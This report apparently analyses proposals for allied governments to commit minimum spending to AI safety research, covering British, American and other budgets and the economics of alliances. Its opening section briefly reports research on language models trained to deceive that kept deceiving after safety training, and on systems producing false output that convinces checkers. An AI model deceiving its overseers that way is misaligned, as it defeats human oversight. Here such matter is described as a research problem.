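# Minimum national spending commitments on AI safety research among allied governments

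## What is a minimum spending commitment, and who has proposed one for AI safety research?

A minimum spending commitment is a promise by several governments that each will spend at least a stated amount, or a stated share of its income or research budget, on a common purpose. Governments have made similar promises about defence, foreign aid and scientific research. Since 2023 some prominent computer scientists have asked for one on AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, test them for dangerous capabilities and limit the harm they can do. By December 2026 no group of governments appeared to have adopted one for AI safety research.

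### What the money would pay for

In one example of AI safety research, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to find weaknesses in a superhuman Go-playing AI, and the programs beat it. Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to deceive, put them through safety training, and found that the deception persisted. At RAND, an American research organisation, Mouton and colleagues ran an exercise in which people played attackers, to study how AI might help someone plan a large biological attack. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) describes other unsolved problems. Nobody can yet explain the inner workings of a large model, so testing proceeds by trial and error. More capable systems also get better at producing false output that convinces the people checking it.

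An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain launched the first at the AI safety summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, according to UKTIN, a British telecoms innovation network. Now called the AI Security Institute, it tests the most powerful models before companies release them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a much larger CAISI that would evaluate models for catastrophic risks on its own high-security computers, give the President emergency assessments, and research reliability and security. Only part of this work is research in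 the ordinary sense, so governments would have to decide whether a spending commitment covers the rest.

Much AI safety research is a public good, meaning that one party's use of it leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. If a Canadian laboratory publishes a reliable way to detect deceptive model outputs, Japan can use the method the same week for free. Each government therefore has a reason to free ride, that is, to use the results and let others pay for them. But a government also has a reason to contribute if its spending brings it a private benefit, one that others do not share, such as jobs or a staff of people who understand the models. Where that benefit is too small to get the research funded, a shared minimum could help, because each government pays on the understanding that the others are paying too.

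### The four choices in any commitment

Whoever drafts a commitment has to decide which spending counts towards it, what to measure it against, when it applies, and what happens to a government that falls short.

The definition of AI safety research spending can be narrow, covering only grants to university laboratories, for example, or wide enough to include a safety institute's whole budget and much of cybersecurity. A wide definition makes the commitment easier to meet but less useful, because a government can meet it by relabeling money it already spends. Supporters want spending that would not have happened without the commitment.

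The three main ways to set the minimum are as a share of GDP, as a share of the government's AI research budget, or as a fixed sum. In a hypothetical country with a GDP of $2 trillion and a government AI research budget of $600 million a year, minimums of 0.01% of GDP, one third of the AI research budget, and a flat $200 million would all require $200 million in the first year. If the government later doubles its AI research budget, the one-third rule requires $400 million, while the other two still require $200 million. If it halves the budget, the one-third rule requires only $100 million, so the government can keep its commitment while spending less on safety. A recession that cuts GDP by 5% lowers the GDP-based minimum to $190 million. The fixed sum stays at $200 million, but after ten years of 3% annual inflation it buys what about $149 million bought at the start.

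The measure used to set a commitment also determines who pays most. A share of GDP requires more from rich countries, a flat sum is the greatest burden on small ones, and a share of the AI research budget requires nothing from a government that funds no AI research. Older international commitments mostly use national income. NATO members measure defence spending against GDP. Donor countries measure official development assistance (ODA), which is government aid to developing countries as the OECD's Development Assistance Committee defines and counts it, against national income. Joint research targets usually use R&D intensity, a country's total spending on research and development as a share of its GDP.

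A minimum spending commitment is a promise by each government to spend at least a set amount, or a set share of a stated total, every year. A spending target is a promise to reach a certain level by a given date, so a government that has done nothing four years into a ten-year target has not yet broken its promise. Under a minimum, the first budget shows whether the government is keeping its promise. The drawback of a minimum is that the full amount is due from the first year and could exceed the field's absorptive capacity, which is how much extra money it can use well in a given year with the people, computing power and institutions it has.

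Commitments also differ in what happens when a government misses them. A commitment is binding if a treaty, a statute or an assessed contribution makes it a legal duty. (An assessed contribution is a payment that members of an international body owe under an agreed formula, usually based on national income.) A peer-pressured commitment is a political promise enforced only by published figures, mutual review and criticism from other governments. This choice is independent of the one about timing. A parliament can write a distant target into law, and ministers can announce an annual minimum that no court will enforce. Peer pressure depends on governments calculating their figures in the same way, so a vague definition of what counts weakens it more than might be expected.

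### The call for one third

The figure that recurs in this debate, one third, dates from October 2023. Bengio and colleagues asked large technology companies and public funding bodies to put "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" into safety and ethical use, a level they described as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". Their paper's two dozen signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and the economist Daniel Kahneman. Mukherjee (2023) reported the proposal in *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter* on 24 October, a week before the Bletchley summit.

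Bengio and colleagues argue mainly that humanity puts vast resources into making AI more powerful and far less into making it safe. They add that some of the technical problems are unlikely to go away just because systems become more capable. These arguments support spending much more on safety, but they don't explain why the share should be one third. The paper gives no calculation for that figure and describes it only as comparable to spending on capabilities. This is imprecise, because a funder that gives one third to safety and the rest to capabilities spends twice as much on capabilities. The two amounts match only if another third goes to something else. The figure is therefore best read as a judgement about priorities. Economists such as Charles Jones have since approached the question of how much to spend more formally.

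A week later, the same fraction appeared in a second document as a "minimum spending commitment". The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, first met that October at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. In the resulting statement, dated 31 October, IDAIS (2023) called on leading AI developers to commit one third of their AI R&D to safety, and on government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance "in at least the same proportion". The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) includes the statement in English and Chinese. In the slightly more exact Chinese version, developers should spend at least one third of their AI R&D funds on safety research.

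Nineteen people signed, including six whose names were also on the previous week's paper (Bengio, Yao, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Gillian Hadfield and Ya-Qin Zhang). The two calls are therefore better treated as two versions of one proposal than as independent support for the number.

The versions differ in what they would count. Bengio and colleagues include "ethical use", which could cover work on bias or misinformation. The government half of the IDAIS statement covers safety and governance research, but only at universities and non-profits. Read literally, it would give Britain no credit for research done in-house by its own institute, which is very unlikely to have been the intention. The statement also does not specify what total the government's proportion is measured against, although the obvious reading is the government's own spending on AI R&D. Neither document sets a deadline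 or any consequence for governments that do not comply. Both address governments in general, each acting on its own budget, and neither proposes a group of allies whose members owe the spending to one another.

The paper appeared in *Science* on 20 May 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. The University of Oxford's accompanying press release, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), contains the same request. Co-author Hadfield was blunter than the paper: "Spending one-third on ensuring safety and ethical use should be the minimum."

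The release also contains two figures meant to show the shortfall. One is an estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concern safety. If funding is divided in the same way as publications, which is a big assumption, raising safety's share to one third would multiply it at least elevenfold. The other is the American safety institute's budget, then $10 million a year, compared with $6.7 billion for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This comparison is some evidence of how seriously a state takes oversight of a risky product, but weaker evidence about research, because the FDA's job is to regulate food and medicines.

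### What governments signed instead

The *Science* paper appeared the day before leaders met in Seoul for the second AI safety summit. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union agreed there on 21 May 2024 to the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the UK government. The statement was the closest allied governments had come by then to a joint position on safety research, but it set no amount, budget share or deadline for spending.

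The Seoul statement describes cooperation in fairly cautious terms. The signatories commend the work of creating or expanding public institutions, including safety institutes, and declare a "shared ambition" to develop an international network. They intend to make their technical methods compatible, and they list steps that this "may include", such as sharing information about models and jointly building evaluations and data sets, several of them only "where appropriate". They also intend to coordinate their efforts to "define priorities" and "report progress". This has some bearing on money, because a spending commitment that relies on peer pressure needs regular reporting, but the governments did not set a level of spending to report against.

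The companion document, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), supports efforts to create or expand safety institutes and research programmes, again in general terms. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* describes two further agreements from the same two days. In one, sixteen companies promised, among other things, to keep investing in their ability to evaluate safety. In the other, a broader statement signed by ministers from 27 countries and the EU, research funding was mentioned in a passage on innovation that urged governments to prioritise investment in AI as a whole. More money for AI in general would leave safety's share of funding unchanged or reduce it.

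### Proposals since Seoul

The closest proposal to a shared minimum came from the scientists' meeting in Venice that September. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds, financed by states, philanthropists and corporations. The funds would pay for basic safety research and for verification, meaning ways to check a developer's or another state's claims about its AI systems. They should grow to "a significant fraction of global AI research and development expenditures". This was more collective than the 2023 request, since the money would go into common funds, but it was also vaguer. The statement gave no figure for "significant", used a worldwide total that includes everything companies spend, and did not propose how much each state should pay. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around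 the world* summarises the statement from the July 2025 Shanghai meeting as a call for safety assurance from developers, verifiable red lines and safer methods of development, and mentions no spending share.

In the United States, policy organisations have proposed fixed sums for a single institution, CAISI. The Institute for Progress (IFP) wants Congress to give it "at least $84 million per year". The Federation of American Scientists estimates that its proposed expansion of CAISI would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and then $67 million to $155 million a year to run. The IFP figure is a true minimum with a named payer and recipient, and Congress could make it law. But it would commit only the United States to funding CAISI, and doesn't set an amount for other countries such as Japan or Germany.

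Other proposals set minimum shares of computing power inside AI companies. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives two examples. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to the alignment of superintelligent systems. In 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed minimum shares of computing power for transparent safety research and for customers. Neither would draw on a government budget. But with these commitments, as with a government's, outsiders would struggle to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and some genuine safety research does both.

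No proposal from 2025 or 2026 for a spending minimum shared among allied governments has come to light, and the joint statements governments issued in 2026 do not include one. There is interest in sharing the burden. The Korea Times opinion piece *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) urges middle powers, which lack the computing capacity to build rival frontier models, to pool their resources, and argues that voluntary steps should eventually lead to binding rules. But pooling is a weaker commitment than a spending minimum, because each government could contribute very little.

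## How much do allied governments spend on AI safety research now?

Britain has the clearest public figure. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) plans to give the AI Security Institute £60 million a year until March 2030, which is about 0.002% of British GDP. *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026) announces another £120 million. For most of Britain's allies, the available figures are older or cover only part of the work, so they cannot be added into a reliable total.

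The American figure in the table below comes from *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers on AI* (2024), a comparison by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington. The South Korean and Australian figures come from *FACT SHEET*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in November 2024. These two figures cover only research on synthetic content, meaning AI-generated text, images, sound and video.

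| Government | Sum announced | Years covered | Per year | Share of GDP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, plan of October 2025 | £240m | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60m | 0.002% | DSIT |
| UK, with the addition of October 2026 | £360m | The same four years, if the institute spends it all by then | £90m | 0.003% | DSIT, HM Treasury |
| US, safety institute only, 2024 | Up to $10m | Fiscal 2024/25 | Up to $10m | 0.00003% | Center for AI Policy |
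| South Korea, synthetic content only | $7.2m | Four years | $1.8m | 0.0001% | NIST |
| Australia, synthetic content only | A$2.2m | Yearly, no end date | A$2.2m | 0.00008% | NIST |
| Canada, EU, Singapore | More than $10m each by September 2024 | Several years | Not established | Not established | Center for AI Policy |
| France, Japan | No institute budget announced by September 2024 | – | Not established | Not established | Center for AI Policy |
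| Germany | Not established | – | Not established | Not established | – |

"Not established" means the amount is unknown, not zero. Several of these governments have probably announced funding since 2024. The shares use rounded GDP figures of £3 trillion for the UK, $29 trillion for the US, $1.9 trillion for South Korea and A$2.7 trillion for Australia.

Britain planned to spend £240 million on the institute over four years, or £60 million a year. That is 0.002% of its £3 trillion GDP. At 0.01% of GDP, the rate in the earlier hypothetical example, Britain would have to spend £300 million a year, five times as much.

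### The AI Security Institute's budget

The £240 million comes from the Spending Review of June 2025, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years ahead. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that it was part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, so the institute's share was 12%. Bengio and colleagues asked for one third of AI research budgets, and one third of the £2 billion would be £667 million. This comparison is rough because the £2 billion also pays for things like a twentyfold expansion of public computing capacity.

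According to yearly figures that DSIT published in October 2025, the institute had £66 million in 2025/26 and was to get £60 million in each of the next four years, a 9% cut from 2025/26. DSIT described the money as funding to "maintain current operations". With inflation at 2% a year, the £60 million for 2029/30 would buy what about £56.5 million buys in 2026/27.

Other research bodies did better in the same plans. Funding for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs ambitious and risky projects, rises from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30. The institute gets about 0.4% of DSIT's £58.5 billion research budget for the four years, which grows faster than inflation.

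DSIT also warns that these figures are a guide and may not match what it spends. It can move money between years, reallocate it when a programme underspends, and cut back investments that disappoint. This flexibility is reasonable for a research budget, but it would complicate a spending minimum. A government could announce £60 million, spend £50 million and still point to a plan that met its promise. Anyone checking would need the final accounts, which come out later and attract less attention.

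### The extra £120 million

On 24 October 2026 HM Treasury announced "an additional £120 million investment" in the institute, to pay for research, technical standards and the testing of new AI systems. The Chancellor, John Healey, included the money in his Budget four days later (Koopman, 2026, *Budget 2026*). Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also describes it as additional.

None of these accounts gives the number of years that the £120 million covers, although the Treasury did give a period for a much smaller item in the same announcement, £23 million over three years for an institute that studies the economic effects of AI. DSIT's existing plans run to March 2030, so perhaps the most likely period is the three financial years from April 2027. In that case, the institute receiving the £120 million would get £40 million more each year, and its budget would rise by two thirds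 to £100 million. If the government instead spent everything in one year, the budget would jump to £180 million and then fall back to £60 million. The institute could hire permanent staff with three years of extra funding but would struggle to do so with one.

The annual average is less uncertain. If the institute spends all £120 million of the new money by March 2030 and keeps the £240 million it already had, it will have £360 million over four years, or £90 million a year, which is 0.003% of GDP. DSIT had published its baseline a year earlier, so outsiders can later check whether the £120 million was added to it.

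The Straits Times connects the increase with security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. It also reports that two days before the announcement, governments and companies had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The trade association techUK had also pressed for more money for the institute in its submission before the Budget, according to its *Budget Bytes* (2026). Britain raised its spending by half without any promise to its allies, but it did so when the risks were in the news. Supporters of a minimum worry about years when the risks get less attention, and the flat budget of October 2025 is some evidence that the worry is justified.

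### How much of the British package is safety research?

The £120 million was one item in a much larger set of measures. techUK counts at least £415 million for "AI security", made up of:

- £165 million for biosecurity, including a £100 million laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats
- £120 million for the AI Security Institute
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure
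- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield", which will use AI agents to defend against cyberattacks

Koopman also reports £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit and £24 million for cyber security in hospitals, schools and other public services. These bring the total to £479 million, four times the institute's share.

Most of the difference pays for using AI to protect people against other threats. A laboratory that uses AI to spot new pathogens may be an excellent investment, but it does not make AI systems behave as intended. The agentic unit is harder to classify. It will detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls, which is plainly AI safety work, though closer to an emergency service than to research. A British minister who wanted to report a large number under a joint commitment could defend £479 million, while a strict critic would accept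 only part of the £120 million. The rules for what counts would therefore affect Britain's reported spending more than the Budget did.

The Treasury set aside another £60 million for a scheme through which the government buys research from British companies. The scheme covers health and care as well as AI security, assurance (checking that an AI system meets stated standards) and safe adoption. The published breakdown doesn't show how much of the money is for safety.

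### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute also leads the Alignment Project, the closest thing in these figures to several countries paying for the same research. The project began in summer 2025 and funds research on alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI systems to act reliably as people intend. In February 2026, DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* reported that over £27 million was available and announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. A second round was due to open that summer.

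Grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the AI Security Institute. Researchers can also get cloud computing, credits for using commercial AI models, and advice from the institute's alignment team. If the first 60 projects had received the whole £27 million, their grants would have averaged £450,000. The true average is probably lower, because the fund planned a second round.

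The funders are a mixture of public bodies, companies and philanthropists. The public bodies include Australia's AI Safety Institute and two British agencies, ARIA and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British science. The companies include OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Other funders include the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, Halcyon Futures and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

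DSIT gives an individual amount for only one funder, OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. It doesn't say whether the rest is mostly public or private, or how much Australia contributed. Under a shared minimum, each government would need to show the others what it had paid. The fund does show that institutions in different countries can pool money and let a single body choose the projects, but each funder decided for itself how much to give, and none promised the others to keep giving.

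Adding the £27 million to the institute's budget to get a British total would also be a mistake. DSIT funds UKRI and ARIA under the same plans that set out the institute's £60 million, and some of the rest of the £27 million comes from abroad. A careless count could include the same grant twice, in the budget of the agency that provided the money and in that of the fund that spent it.

Besides the Alignment Project, the AI Security Institute also awards grants through a £5 million Challenge Fund. The fund offers up to £200,000 per project for research on problems such as the misuse of AI and failures in critical systems, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The institute puts its grant funding at more than £15 million, without saying over what period. Even if it had paid out £15 million in a single year, that would be only a quarter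 of a £60 million budget. Much of the rest must go on the institute's own staff, testing and research.

### The United States and other allies

In September 2024 Haley Stevens, a Democratic member of Congress, complained in a committee session about the $10 million budget of the American AI safety institute, which has since become CAISI. The US ranked last in the Center for AI Policy's comparison of announced funding totals, behind the UK, the EU, Canada and Singapore.

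The ranking changes when the totals are converted to yearly amounts. The other governments had announced money for several years at a time, so their figures shrink while the American one stays about the same. On that basis the group called US funding "middling at best" rather than last. The yearly comparison is partly guesswork, because the EU had not said how long its initial budget would last and the group assumed five years. If the budget covered three years instead, the EU's yearly figure would be two thirds higher.

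The comparison is out of date because it describes CAISI under a previous name and an earlier administration. It doesn't cover CAISI's 2026 budget. It also includes only the institute's own funding. A full national figure would have to include any grants American universities receive for AI safety research from the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic science outside medicine.

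IFP wants Congress to guarantee CAISI $84 million a year, which is close to £60 million at an exchange rate of about $1.35 to the pound and would give it a similar cash budget to the British institute's. Because the American economy is much larger, that is only about 0.0003% of GDP, roughly one seventh of the share Britain had planned before October 2026. Matching Britain's 0.002% would cost the US about $580 million a year. Which comparison is fairer depends on what the money is for. Comparing cash suits testing, since testing a new model costs about the same in London as in Washington, but a rule for sharing research costs among countries would more naturally use GDP.

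Less is clear about the other governments' spending. Canada, the EU and Singapore had each announced more than $10 million by September 2024, while France and Japan had not yet published budgets for their institutes. An institute without a published budget may still have staff and computers, since the ministry or agency that houses it can pay for them from its general funds. Germany signed the Seoul statement in 2024 but was not a separate founding member of the international network of safety institutes, where the EU has a seat. If EU spending counts towards a joint commitment, the participants will have to decide whether to credit it to Germany and other member states, and in what proportion.

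### The joint pledge of November 2024

Allied governments have once announced money for AI safety research together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Ahead of the meeting, the network announced more than $11 million for research on the risks of synthetic content, such as fraud and sexual images made without consent. NIST lists the contributions:

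| Funder | Pledge |
|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | $3.8m in that fiscal year |
| Australia, through its science agency CSIRO | $1.42m (A$2.2m) a year |
| South Korea | $1.8m a year for four years |
| Knight Foundation | $3m |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI developers and philanthropists | $1m |
| Omidyar Network | $0.25m |

With one year of the Australian and South Korean funding, these amounts total $11.27 million, which matches the headline figure. With all four years of the South Korean funding, the total is $16.67 million. The headline figure therefore combines one-off grants with the first instalment of longer promises and is not an annual budget.

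Only three of the ten members contributed money, a total of about $7 million in the first year. Foundations and the AI Safety Fund supplied the other $4.25 million. The $7 million somewhat overstates government spending on research, because the American share was for developing and deploying responsible AI in countries that receive US aid, and research on synthetic content was only one of its uses.

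It is unclear how much of this the funders paid. The largest government contribution looks the most doubtful, since the US government froze most foreign aid in January 2025 and closed USAID later that year. South Korea's pledge was the best designed of the three because it specified an annual sum, a number of years and the programme that would spend the money, which is most of what a spending minimum would need. But it bound only South Korea, and NIST's list includes no consequence for a funder that stopped paying.

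### Why the figures are hard to compare

Differences in period and definition explain part of the difficulty. Another part is that safety institutes do several jobs with one budget. The AI Security Institute tests models, carries out research, and advises policymakers in Britain and allied countries. These jobs overlap. The same team may well develop a better way to test whether a model can help build a weapon, which is research, and then apply that method to the next model, which is a service. DSIT publishes one figure for all of this work, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the £60 million is research.

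Contributions in kind are even harder to put into a table. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered Britain's new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits, which let researchers use the companies' models for free. That is twice the £100 million of public money for the laboratory, but the companies set their own prices, so supplying the credits may cost them far less than £200 million, and the laboratory may never use them all. Computing provided by governments is also hard to count. If a safety institute runs its experiments on a public supercomputer, the cost may appear in a different budget, and the country will then seem to spend less than one whose institute rents computing.

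International indices could in principle resolve this by assessing every government on the same questions. The most recent index, by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), appears in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a study for the World Internet Conference. The study's writing group was based mainly at Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The index uses public information up to 31 August 2026 to assess how well prepared 24 countries are to manage the risks of advanced AI. It grades each country on 22 indicators, from S (highest) through A, B and C to D.

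Two items concern money. One records whether a government has published a dedicated budget for AI governance, and the other records whether it has set up dedicated funding for AI safety research. Both are yes-or-no questions, so a government with a £1 million fund gets the same mark as one with £100 million, and a government that cut its fund by 90% would keep its mark.

The grading rules give money even less weight than that. For the top grade in safety research, a country needs a national research body or programme, dedicated funding, an official method for assessing risk, and a published government report. For an A, the second-highest grade, it needs the research body, the report, and either the funding or the method. A country can therefore earn an A with no dedicated research fund. This is defensible in an index of preparedness, and Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh say they do not mean to rank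 countries. But it leaves governments without a common record of spending on AI safety research like those that NATO and the OECD's aid committee compile every year from their members' figures.

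## How does AI safety research differ from defence as a cost that allies share?

NATO members have argued for decades about which of them pay too little for their common defence. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) argue in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* that large members tend to pay more than their share, and the alliance as a whole spends too little, because each government follows its own interest. The theory covers any group of countries that pays for something they all use, so it gives a first guess at how allies would share the cost of AI safety research, though its accuracy depends on how closely that research resembles defence.

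### Why the largest ally pays

An army that deters an attack on an alliance protects every member, whatever each one spends. Olson and Zeckhauser reckoned that once NATO was defending Germany and France, defending Belgium cost almost nothing extra. Each government pays the full cost of any extra defence it buys but counts only the benefit to its own country, so it buys less than its allies would like. A large country has more to protect and buys more than a small one, which may then already have as much defence as it wants.

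For example, suppose three allies value their combined spending, G, at 6 ln G, 3 ln G and 1 ln G, where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm rises ever more slowly, so each extra unit of spending is worth less than the one before. An extra unit is worth about 6/G to the largest ally, 3/G to the middle one and 1/G to the smallest, and it costs 1 to whichever ally buys it.

The largest ally keeps buying until an extra unit is worth only what it costs, which happens when G reaches 6. Another unit is then worth 0.5 to the middle ally and 0.17 to the smallest. Neither will pay 1 for it, so the largest pays 6 and the others pay nothing. But the three together value an extra unit at 10/G, so the best total for the group is 10. Suppose they agree to spend 10 and split it 6, 3 and 1, in proportion to how much each values the result.

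| Ally | Net benefit if the largest pays 6 alone | Net benefit if they pay 6, 3 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 4.75 | 7.82 |
| Middle | 5.38 | 3.91 |
| Smallest | 1.79 | 1.30 |
| Total | 11.92 | 13.03 |

The group gains 1.11, but the largest ally gains about 3.1 and the other two lose. The middle ally's spending rises from 0 to 3, while the extra protection is worth only 1.53 to it. Both smaller allies therefore have good reason to refuse a minimum that looks fair and would benefit the group. A split that requires less spending from them can leave all three better off.

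The largest ally can't force the others to pay by threatening to stop paying, because they have no reason to believe the threat. If they did believe it, the middle ally would buy 3 units for itself, and the largest would enjoy them for free, with a net benefit of 6.59 instead of 4.75. But with only 3 units in place, another unit is worth 2 to the largest ally and costs 1, so it would top the total up to 6. The middle ally can work this out in advance and pay nothing.

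Olson and Zeckhauser give two reasons why small allies have the better bargaining position. A large country hurts itself more by withholding its contribution, because it values the common force more. It also has less to gain, since the most it can win is a small ally's contribution. In defence, the threat to withhold is weaker still, because an enemy might attack before the small ally responded. The United States would face less immediate danger from pausing AI safety research than from disbanding its army, but it would be very unlikely to stop studying American AI models to punish Canada.

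Threats between equals don't work much better in a large group. In the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett argues that two countries sharing a polluted lake can each credibly threaten to resume polluting if the other does, because neither wants to clean up alone. But when many countries cooperate, stopping in order to punish one of them harms all the rest, so the others usually carry on. The other parties to the Kyoto Protocol on climate change went ahead after the United States stayed out. If one of ten allies with a joint minimum for safety research stopped paying, the others would probably carry on too.

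### The evidence, and a different way to share costs

The example exaggerates the free riding. Olson and Zeckhauser point out that free protection is like extra income, and a country may spend some of that income on more defence. Small allies then pay something, though still less than their share. In the extreme case, a government spends everything it saves on more defence, and the free riding disappears. This can happen in an all-out war, as when Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American forces grew. A severe AI emergency might have a similar effect, but a spending minimum is supposed to work in ordinary years as well.

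Olson and Zeckhauser tested their theory on 14 NATO members. In 1964 the United States spent 9.0% of its gross national product (GNP) on defence, and Luxembourg spent 1.7%. Across the 14, the rank correlation between a country's GNP and the share it spent on defence was 0.49, where 1 would mean identical rankings. That is a moderate relationship in a small sample, and America's ambitions as a superpower could explain some of it. They found a similar pattern at the United Nations, even though it sets its members' contributions by a formula. In 1961 larger countries were more likely to pay their full assessment or exceed it, with a correlation of 0.40 across 97 members.

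The most useful test of the theory is NATO's shared pipelines and supply depots. Members paid for these by negotiated percentages, so each ally bore only part of the cost of any addition. Countries with smaller national incomes tended to spend a larger share of their income on these facilities (a correlation of −0.54), the reverse of the pattern in defence budgets. Olson and Zeckhauser acknowledge that the payment rule was not the only reason. The facilities were also all in continental Europe, brought in foreign currency during construction, and eventually belonged to the host country. But the same governments behaved very differently under a different payment rule, which is better evidence for the theory than the defence budgets alone.

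In the example, if the allies agree to pay 60%, 30% and 10% of every unit, an extra unit costs the largest ally only 0.6, so it wants to buy until 6/G equals 0.6, or G = 10. The middle ally pays 0.3 and the smallest 0.1, and they also want 10, so no ally has to persuade another to spend more. Under a minimum share of GDP, by contrast, a government that goes above its minimum pays the whole cost of the extra research, so each will be tempted to stop at the minimum. The common funds that scientists proposed in Venice in 2024 could use percentage shares, if states agreed on them.

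Percentage shares do not solve the problem of getting countries to join. With those percentages the allies pay 6, 3 and 1 again, and the two smaller allies would still prefer to pay nothing and let the largest provide 6. They would need lower percentages, or some other reason to take part.

Olson and Zeckhauser called moral pressure on small allies "ineffective", because they argued that low contributions reflect national interest rather than a lack of conscience. If they were right, a spending commitment that relied on peer pressure would do little unless governments also had something of their own to gain. NATO's later spending target is the main test of their claim.

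### What the payer keeps for itself

Portugal fits the theory badly. It ranked thirteenth of the 14 countries by GNP but second by the share of GNP it spent on defence, 7.7%. Olson and Zeckhauser mention its campaign against the independence movement in Angola, which had nothing to do with NATO but gave Portugal a reason to keep a larger army. That army may also have made the alliance stronger.

Economists later developed this idea into the joint product model, in which the same spending produces one benefit that all allies share and another that only the payer gets. Sandler (1993) discusses both this model and the original in *The Economic Theory of Alliances*, a survey of the research since 1966. A navy, for instance, can deter a common enemy and also protect its own country's fishing grounds. An ally has less reason to wait for others to pay when it keeps more of the benefit for itself.

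Suppose each ally in the example also gains a private benefit of ln g from its own spending, g. The largest now pays about 4.8, the middle 1.7 and the smallest 1.2, for a total of 7.6 instead of 6. The smaller allies contribute, and the largest pays less than before. The total is still too low, since the private benefits also raise the best joint total, to 13. Private benefits reduce free riding, but each ally still ignores the benefit of its spending to the others.

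Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that some mistrust among allies can help an alliance, because countries that do not fully rely on each other keep larger forces. The same could be true of AI safety research, because a French government that completely trusted American tests would have less reason to pay for its own.

Safety research offers a government at least three private benefits, of which expertise is probably the most dependable. A published paper is free, but ministers also need people who understand it and can judge whether a new model is dangerous. Domestic research is one of the main ways to train and keep such people. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) observes that such expertise can be scarce and hard for others to obtain, at least for a time, even where the underlying knowledge is public.

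Early access to models is valuable but less certain. An institute with skilled staff has more to offer a company in return, but the company decides which institutes get access unless the law requires it to admit them. A developer that already works with British and American testers may see little reason to add an eighth or ninth institute, so later entrants could spend as much as Britain did and get less for it.

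A government with its own good tests also has more influence when countries negotiate international standards, which may benefit its companies. This advantage depends partly on being ahead of other countries. If every ally doubles its spending, none necessarily gains influence over the others, although the competition may still increase total research.

All three benefits come mainly from testing and from teams inside government. A grant for mathematical work on alignment gives the funder far fewer benefits that other countries can't share. Governments left to themselves will therefore tend to fund testing first. A spending minimum that counted testing and research equally would let them continue, and the work most exposed to free riding might get very little of the new money. The Alignment Project, which Britain's institute leads, is a partial exception because it pays for research abroad.

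### Sum, best effort and weakest effort

So far the allies' contributions have added up, but *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) showed that this is only one possibility. If three allies spend 6, 3 and 1, each may benefit from the total, 10. In other cases, each benefits only from the largest contribution, 6, or only from the smallest, 1. For example, a sea wall built in sections by different villages protects them only as well as its lowest section does.

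Barrett illustrates the three cases in *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, published in *Resources*. Climate change depends on the sum of all countries' emissions. Deflecting an asteroid would take one successful mission, whoever launched it. Eradicating smallpox required every country to succeed, and the disease could have survived if health workers had failed to contain the last endemic case, in Somalia in 1977.

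Hirshleifer concluded that countries underprovide a good less when it depends on the weakest effort, and more when it depends on the best effort, than when it depends on the sum of all efforts. If the weakest effort counts, a country that cuts its contribution lowers the result for itself as well, and its neighbours cannot make up the difference. A country has no reason to add a smaller effort to another country's larger one when only the best effort counts. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested these predictions in experiments and found strong support for them. Unlike the participants, governments cannot know in advance exactly how research efforts will combine.

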